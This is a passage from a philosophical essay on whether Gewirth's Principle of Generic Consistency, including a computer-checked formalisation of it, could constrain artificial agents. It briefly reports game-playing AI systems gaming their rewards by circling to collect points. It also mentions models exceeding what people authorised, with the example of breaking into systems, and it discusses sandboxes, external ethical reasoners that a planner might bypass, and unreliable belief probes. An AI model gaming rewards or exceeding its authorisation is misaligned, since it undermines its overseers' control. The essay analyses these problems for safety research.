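The same point limits how much internalism can help Gewirth. If sincerely accepting the PGC necessarily motivated an agent, a Gewirthian could say that every consistent agent had some motivation to obey it. But an agent that followed the proof and remained unmoved would, by the same definition, not have sincerely accepted its conclusion. Gewirth could still call that agent inconsistent, but the difficulty would now be getting it to accept the principle rather than getting it to act, and internalism would make neither more likely.

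Häggström calls the full combination of views needed to make a superintelligent machine moral "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but concedes that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning about the paperclip maximiser. Even then, it might not save anyone, because the objectively correct morality might require as much pleasure as possible. A machine that acted on such a morality might use the matter in human bodies to make something that could experience more pleasure. The PGC would at least forbid this, since it protects individual agents and does not add up their pleasures.

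### The recent case against separating intelligence from values

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares moral truths with mathematical ones. A human, a machine and an extraterrestrial will accept the same theorem if the proof is correct. If moral truths are real in the same way, she thinks there is "a decent chance" that people and machines will agree about them. She is not certain, because even then it would be an open question what these truths are and how people or machines discover them. She adds that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it.

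Mathematicians agree because they can show that anyone who rejects a theorem has gone wrong somewhere in the proof. But wanting only paperclips is not obviously incoherent. To show that a paperclip maximiser must accept moral truths as it must accept theorems, the moral realist would need a proof from premises the maximiser already accepts. Gewirth tried to provide one, but it has gaps that moral realism doesn't fill.

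*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises the deeper objection that real intelligence did not develop separately from values. Bostrom puts knowledge and reasoning on one axis and values on another, as classical decision theory does when it specifies an agent's beliefs and preferences independently. But perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", and that scenarios that depend on an absolute separation between intelligence and values are highly unrealistic.

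The strongest of the recent objections is that intelligence could not have developed without values. It is stronger than the others because it does not assume that there are objective moral facts or that knowing them changes anyone's desires. It also fits Gewirth's account of agents, who care about their freedom and well-being because they need them.

But values of this sort need not be moral. A fox's intelligence depends on what foxes need, and this does not make the fox care about hens. An evolved agent may have good reasons to accept stage I of Gewirth's argument and still think it has no reason to care about other agents' needs. The objection also concerns how intelligence evolved, so it applies to artificial systems only to the extent that they acquire their abilities in a similar way. Training on human writing might pass on some human values along with human knowledge, or it might mainly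 pass on an understanding of those values.

The objection is more effective against predictions than against Bostrom's thesis, because a combination can be unrealistic without being impossible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly criticizes people for defending the modest claim that hostile AI is theoretically possible and then reasoning as though they had shown it to be likely. The thesis removes one reason for confidence that an intelligent machine will be good, but it does not establish how probable a bad one is, which depends on how people build and train it.

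### Evidence from AI systems

Dung appeals to how people build AI systems. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward, and the system learns to act in ways that earn more of it. Engineers can train a system to pursue a wide range of rewards, although training works badly if the reward comes too rarely. Even a large and sophisticated model can learn to pursue something as trivial as the score in a video game. Dung takes the reward to correspond roughly to a final goal, and skill at earning it to correspond to intelligence, so on this view final goals and intelligence can vary independently.

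He also cites systems that pursue badly chosen rewards with great skill. In some video games, systems have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles instead of playing as the designers intended. They got better at earning the reward without starting to question whether it was worth earning.

As Dung acknowledges, nobody has shown that every reward capable of teaching a system to win a game could also teach it to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. If only some rewards could, high general intelligence would put some constraint on goals. It is also unclear what would count as the final goal of a system trained by other methods, such as learning to predict examples. And engineers use the reward to shape a system's behaviour, so a system that has learned to earn it need not value it the way Albert values silver.

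Developers and independent evaluators reported in 2025 and 2026 that capable models sometimes go beyond what people have authorised. These reports make it harder to believe that better planning and reasoning will by themselves produce acceptable behaviour. They are weaker evidence for Bostrom's thesis as he stated it. A model may exceed its instructions because it pursues an assigned task too single-mindedly, and a few kinds of misbehaviour do not show that almost any final goal is possible.

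How AI models behave has no bearing on whether Gewirth's or Nagel's arguments are valid. Human beings have always violated one another's rights, and Gewirth knew this when he wrote *Reason and Morality*. A model that breaks into a computer system does not refute his argument any more than a human burglar does. A model that never harmed anyone would not confirm it either, because the model might behave well as a result of its training without having accepted any principle. A critic of Gewirth has to find a step in his argument that does not follow.

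## The proposal to rely on Gewirth's argument for artificial agents, and its computer-checked proof

If every step of Gewirth's argument were sound, engineers might be able to use it as a safeguard. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant machines that act for purposes and reason about consequences at least as well as people do. His argument is short:

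1. Any AGI acts voluntarily for purposes and can reason.
2. Gewirth's argument applies to every agent of this kind and shows that it must accept the PGC.
3. So every AGI must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, including humans.

Kornai added the condition that somebody first turn Gewirth's argument into a formal proof and show that it is conclusive. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller have since written a version that a computer can check.

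### A limit that does not depend on the machine's goals

Kornai took his approach from mathematics, where a rough limit is often enough. Suppose a woman wants a computer to find the best five hundred of her thousand books by comparing every possible selection. An easy lower estimate of the number of selections shows that the computer would need far longer than the lifetime of the universe, so she doesn't have to work out the exact number. Similarly, we can know that an AGI will never square the circle with ruler and compass without knowing what its goals are.

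Kornai hoped to limit the conduct of AGIs in the same way. Engineers would not have to specify a machine's goals or settle what human values are, and the machine would not have to work for the benefit of humanity. He compares the result to the medical maxim "first, do no harm". Gewirth claimed more than this, since he also included a right to help.

Kornai wanted a proof because he thought no physical safeguard was reliable enough. He assumed that natural causes produce a mass extinction about once every hundred million years, and asked that an AGI be no more dangerous than that. To meet this standard, a processor performing 10⁵⁶ operations a year, which he took as the physical limit, could make at most one fatal error in 10⁶⁴ operations. Physicists know most constants to only nine or ten digits, far short of that precision. Because mathematicians also make mistakes, he wanted the proof to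 be fairly simple and checked by a computer.

The comparison with squaring the circle is misleading, though. Kornai expects the logic of AGIs' being to "compel them to behave in a moral fashion", but an inconsistent machine could violate the PGC even if Gewirth were right, whereas no machine can square the circle.

### The obstacles Kornai names

Kornai discusses three difficulties that would remain even if the argument were flawless. An AGI might not recognise humans as agents. It might live with a contradiction, as people do when they eat a slice of cheesecake while admitting that they shouldn't. And any proof is only as reliable as the logic it uses.

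Kornai hoped that more intelligent machines would restrain the less rational ones. Attila the Hun would probably not have followed Gewirth's argument, but stronger agents who accepted it could have stopped him. To support this, Kornai looked for a further theorem, which would show that any system of logic that can prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument must also prove that argument. He thought AGIs that respected the PGC would then have an evolutionary advantage. He calls these remarks speculative.

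Even this theorem would show only that the best reasoners can prove the PGC, not that they would follow it. A machine could use a powerful logic to design turbines and still ignore the PGC. It would gain the advantage of having the logic whether or not it respected anybody's rights. Kornai also says the argument would "trump" Bostrom's orthogonality thesis for AGIs able to understand it, but this again assumes that understanding the argument would change what they pursue.

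### Safety without alignment

Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, present the proposal as an alternative to alignment, which tries to make AI systems follow human values. They object that people disagree too much about values to give engineers a clear target. They also think that a machine gets better at avoiding external constraints as it becomes more capable. If its ethics depended on its rationality, better reasoning would make it safer, a benefit they call a "safety dividend".

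Kornai and colleagues' plan has to deal with Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. They imagine a machine with two parts, a theorem prover and a set of drives that maximise some quantity. If the drives control the prover, the machine might prove the PGC and disregard it. They leave open how to combine the parts and propose trying different designs in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which theorem provers are the machine's only means of acting. There it could produce only verified proofs and could not manufacture paperclips. Developers would work on a shared series of tasks, from logical formulas and mathematical word problems to classical theorems and moral reasoning.

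They acknowledge that much of this is still a research plan. The sandbox would be a fairly safe place to find out which machines reason well. But it could not show whether their reasoning governs their conduct, because a machine that can only prove theorems has no opportunity to act wrongly.

### A logic for "ought" and "I"

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. A person writes down definitions, axioms and steps, and the program checks that each step follows. It does not check that the axioms are true, but a tool called Nitpick can show that they do not contradict one another by finding a small model in which they all hold. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) that an ordinary laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. They say they are not defending Gewirth,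 and that the merits of their work do not depend on Kornai's claim.

For "ought" they use a dyadic deontic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. A deontic logic is a logic of obligation, and a dyadic one can make obligations conditional. The formula O⟨φ / σ⟩ means that φ ought to be the case given σ. Such a logic can handle duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. For example, Albert ought not to steal Brenda's silver, but if he has stolen it, he ought to give it back. Simpler logics can turn such rules into a contradiction, from which anything follows. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, tried a simple logic on some data-protection rules, and their software derived that somebody ought to kill Mary, a person in the example.

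Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalise "I" using the philosopher David Kaplan's theory of contexts. The sentence "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, although the speaker might have been somewhere else. In the formalisation, a context consists of an agent and a world, and a sentence is indexically valid if it is true in every context, at the world of that context. They use indexical validity to represent Gewirth's dialectical necessity because the latter concerns what holds from each agent's own standpoint.

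### The axioms

The definitions and axioms below come from *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof for the Principle of Generic Consistency* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller 2026), the current version of a formalisation first published in 2018. FWB stands for having freedom and well-being. The symbol ◇ₚ means "possibly" and ◇ₐ means "possibly, given the alternatives still open". □ᴰ means "true in every context", and Oᵢφ means that φ ought to be the case, which in this logic requires that φ could be true and could be false. The labels in the left-hand column are informal.

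| Label | In plain words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (definition) | An agent is an individual that acts on some purpose | PPA(a) ≡ ∃E ActsOnPurpose(a, E) |
| Stable agency | An agent in one context is an agent in every context | PPA(a) → □ᴰPPA(a) |
| Purposes | What an agent acts for is good for it | ActsOnPurpose(a, P) → Good(a, P) |
| Means | If a purpose is good for someone, so is what she needs for it | Good(a, P) ∧ NeedsForPurpose(a, M, P) → Good(a, M(a)) |
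| Seeking the good | If something is possible, it ought to be the case given that it is good for someone in every context | ◇ₚφ → O⟨φ / □ᴰGood(a, φ)⟩ |
| Generic needs | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose | NeedsForPurpose(a, FWB, P) |
| Contingency | Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them | ◇ₚFWB(a); ◇ₚ¬FWB(a) |
| Freedom to comply | If something ought to be the case, it ought to be an open possibility | Oᵢφ → Oᵢ◇ₐφ |
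| Interference | Someone interferes with a thing exactly when it is not an open possibility | ∃b InterferesWith(b, φ) ↔ ¬◇ₐφ |
| Right (definition) | To have a right to something is for it to be obligatory that nobody interferes with one's having it | RightTo(a, F) ≡ Oᵢ∀b ¬InterferesWith(b, F(a)) |

In outline, Albert reasons that his purpose is good for him and that he needs freedom and well-being to achieve it, so these are good for him too. He infers that he ought to have them, that it ought to be possible for him to have them, and therefore that nobody ought to interfere. By definition, he then has a right to them.

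The contingency axioms require that an agent be able to lose its freedom and well-being, a vulnerability that Baal lacked. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller included them because, in this logic, nothing that is bound to be the case can be obligatory. The interference axiom is also stranger than it looks, because it implies that somebody has interfered with Albert even if an earthquake destroyed his only way out of the cellar.

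### Added premises and two conclusions

While building the proof, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found that Gewirth's argument needed premises he had not fully stated. They added the axiom about seeking the good and the assumption of stable agency, spelled out what interference is, and strengthened "ought implies can" to "ought implies ought to be possible". They call these problems minor, and the strengthened principle is close to Gewirth's own words about the window in the gas-filled cellar. But critics of stage II reject roughly what these additions supply.

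Fuenmayor and Benzmüller prove two versions of the conclusion:

- **Weak:** from each agent's own perspective, "I have a right to freedom and well-being" is true.
- **Strong:** from each agent's perspective, "Every agent has a right to freedom and well-being" is true.

An amoralist could accept the weak version, which amounts to distributive universalisation. The strong version gives Albert a reason to leave Brenda's silver alone, because from his perspective she has the right too.

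Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the move from "I" to all individuals uses only logic and no universal moral principle. That is true of the last inference in the weak proof, which generalises over perspectives. In the strong proof, however, the axiom about seeking the good already applies to every individual from every perspective, so it implies that, from Albert's perspective, what is necessarily good for Brenda ought to be the case.

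### What the computer has checked

Isabelle has verified that both conclusions follow from the axioms in the chosen logic. This is an achievement, since philosophers had argued for decades about whether Gewirth's conclusion followed from any premises he was entitled to. But someone can accept the proof and still reject an axiom. For example, a geometer who studies the surface of a sphere agrees that Euclid's axioms imply that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, but denies that those axioms are true of triangles on a sphere.

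The axiom about seeking the good, as written, also has consequences that nobody wants. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O⟨φ / σ⟩ can hold only if φ and σ are true together at some world. Let φ be Albert's *lacking* freedom and well-being. The following argument is short enough to check by hand:

1. It is possible for Albert to lack them, by the contingency axioms.
2. So he ought to lack them, given that lacking them is good for him in every context.
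3. This conditional obligation can hold only if its condition is true at some world. But whether something is good for him in every context does not vary between worlds, so the condition is true everywhere.
4. So lacking freedom and well-being is good for Albert in every context, and he ought to lack them.

The argument does not use Albert's purposes, or even the fact that he is an agent. Similar reasoning shows that somebody ought to interfere with his freedom and well-being, although the same axioms also imply that nobody ought to. Nitpick finds no inconsistency because the logic allows conflicting obligations. The full proof, in the file *GewirthArgument*, never uses the line "purpose E is good for me" after stating it, because the axiom about seeking the good supplies a good purpose by itself.

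This mistake seems repairable. The axiom could require an obligation only when something is possible *and* good for the individual in every context:

◇ₚφ ∧ □ᴰGood(a, φ) → O⟨φ / □ᴰGood(a, φ)⟩

The proof would then have to start from Albert's purposes, as Gewirth intended. Stable agency implies that Albert has some purpose in every context, so freedom and well-being are good for him in every context. The remaining steps still follow. The problem is therefore in how the axiom is written, and it does not refute Gewirth.

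An amoralist can still reject the repaired axiom, because it moves from "good for Albert" to "ought to be the case" without specifying by whose standard. The logic has a single function for obligation, which takes no agent as an argument, so Albert cannot use it to say that his release ought to happen by the standard of his own needs but not by the standard of Brenda's. That distinction was the main difficulty in stage II. The amoralist can also reject freedom to comply, for the same reason they can reject the middle step of Gewirth's second derivation.

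A critic can block stage III by limiting the axiom about seeking the good to the agent whose perspective is in question, and by letting obligations vary from one agent to another. The weak conclusion would then still follow, but not the strong one. A computer check cannot establish whether the critic's axioms or Gewirth's are better, so the proof does not meet Kornai's condition. The proof does require both sides to state which premises they dispute.

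### Whether an artificial system has chosen purposes

Even if philosophers agreed on the axioms, Kornai's proposal would apply only to systems that are agents, and the formalisation doesn't show how to identify them. "ActsOnPurpose" is an undefined symbol that the axioms connect to other symbols, so someone has to decide whether it is true of a particular machine.

Kornai thinks AGIs meet Gewirth's conditions just by being AGIs. He says any machine capable of nondeterministic computation has the essential features of agency. In such a computation, a program can continue in more than one way from the same point. This criterion is too broad. A program that picks a delivery route at random from several equally short ones could have taken another route, but it has not chosen to deliver anything and does not regard delivery as worthwhile.

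Excluding every system whose designers gave it its goals would also be too strict, as with the reflective paperclip maximiser. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argues that implanted goals are compatible with autonomy as long as the machine acts on coherent reasons. The relevant test for Gewirth is whether a system can ask if its assigned task is worth doing and act on the answer, and performing the task well does not show this ability.

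Kornai's distinction between agents and instruments creates a further problem. He says that a system with a compulsion too strong for it to override is an instrument, and that its creator is responsible for what it does. A machine that could not stop making paperclips would then fall outside Gewirth's argument, although it is just the sort of machine that people wanted a safeguard against. The distinction may still be a sensible way to assign blame.

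### Deriving a principle and acting on it

Isabelle can verify a proof of the strong conclusion, but nobody supposes that the PGC governs what Isabelle does. The principle would govern a system only if the system used it when deciding how to act.

Hooker, who developed his account with Tae Wan Kim, tries to close this gap by redefining action. He counts behaviour as action only if we can explain it by coherent reasons as well as by physical causes. If a household robot leaves the dishes because its joints are rusting and a mechanic has told it to avoid water, we can reasonably treat it as an agent. Hooker also holds that reasons are universal, so anyone who acts for a reason adopts a policy for everybody with the same reason. If I lie merely because it is convenient, I adopt a policy under which nobody would believe such lies, so my reason for lying is self-defeating. He concludes that the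 reasons behind unethical behaviour are incoherent, so such behaviour is not action, and a truly autonomous machine is therefore ethical.

This conclusion depends on how Hooker defines action. If Albert takes the silver, Hooker must say that he was not acting, whereas Gewirth can say that he acted wrongly. The theft happens under either description. The claim about universal reasons also needs the step that the amoralist disputes, because Albert can agree that every burglar has a similar reason without adopting a policy for them all. Hooker also argues that an ethical machine would not reprogram itself to avoid ethics, because doing so would be unethical. This assumes that engineers have already built such a machine, when they still have to work out how to build one and how to tell whether they have succeeded. Hooker does expect ethical programming to have bugs, and recommends safeguards.

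Another approach is to impose the principle from outside. Benzmüller and colleagues describe a system in which an AI planner suggests actions and a separate ethical reasoner assesses them before they are carried out. The planner need not accept the PGC or even represent it. This avoids the question of motivation but gives up Kornai's idea that a machine's own rationality would restrain it. Engineers could also install a different principle in the same way. Safety would depend on whether the reasoner interpreted the planner's suggestions correctly and whether the planner could bypass it.

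Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, asks what it would take for a system to be committed to a norm instead of merely conforming to it. A car that cannot go faster than thirty miles an hour conforms to the speed limit without being committed to it. A driver who breaks the limit by mistake may still be committed to it if she accepts criticism and tries to do better. For the same reason, a machine could violate the PGC once and still be committed to it.

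It is hard to tell from a machine's internal workings whether it accepts the PGC. Fleig-Goldstein cites evidence that methods for detecting beliefs in language models can fail when researchers merely negate a sentence. The probability that a model will say something is also a poor measure of belief, because the model may have goals other than telling the truth. A model's statement that it accepts the PGC is therefore weak evidence that it does.

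He proposes a behavioural test, on which a system is committed to a norm if and only if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards it. A system has this capacity if, when its internal limits change, it can change how it thinks to keep doing as well as those limits allow. Suppose a care robot asks patients for consent before lifting them, and engineers then reduce its memory so that it can no longer hold long conversations. A committed robot would find a shorter way to ask, whereas one that had only learned a routine might skip the question.

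This is a better test than asking the robot what it believes, but it may not be enough. A robot that wanted only to avoid complaints would also find a shorter way to ask, so engineers would have to watch how it treated patients who could not complain. Even if a robot passed, its commitment might come from training rather than from any argument. The test could therefore help to make machines safer without supporting Kornai's claim about where their morality comes from.

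### Recognising human beings as agents

The PGC protects agents, so a machine that follows it perfectly will protect people only if it classifies them as agents. Kornai warns that people deny rights to their opponents by declaring them subhuman, and that an AGI could do the same to humanity. He suggests that people could treat one another better, that engineers could build the machine to recognise agents and to value this ability too much to give it up, or that somebody might prove that every agent ought to equip itself with such an ability.

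The last suggestion resembles Beyleveld's precautionary argument that Albert should treat anything that behaves like an agent as an agent. But a machine can follow this advice only if it detects the behaviour. A program that plans a reservoir might represent the people in a valley only as a relocation cost. It could accept the PGC, apply it to everything it regarded as an agent and still flood their houses without contradicting itself.

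The formalisation assumes that this problem does not arise. The axiom of stable agency implies that if Brenda is an agent from her own perspective, she is also an agent from Albert's. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe this as a kind of ability to recognise other agents, and they note that Kornai's proposal assumes a machine can recognise itself and humans as agents. But the axiom rules out mistakes about who is an agent without giving a machine any method for avoiding them.

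A system trained on human writing would probably recognise people more easily than the reservoir program would, since much of that writing describes what people want and how they try to get it. Engineers could test this by asking it to identify everyone whose plans a proposed action would disrupt, including people who appear in its data only as addresses or costs.
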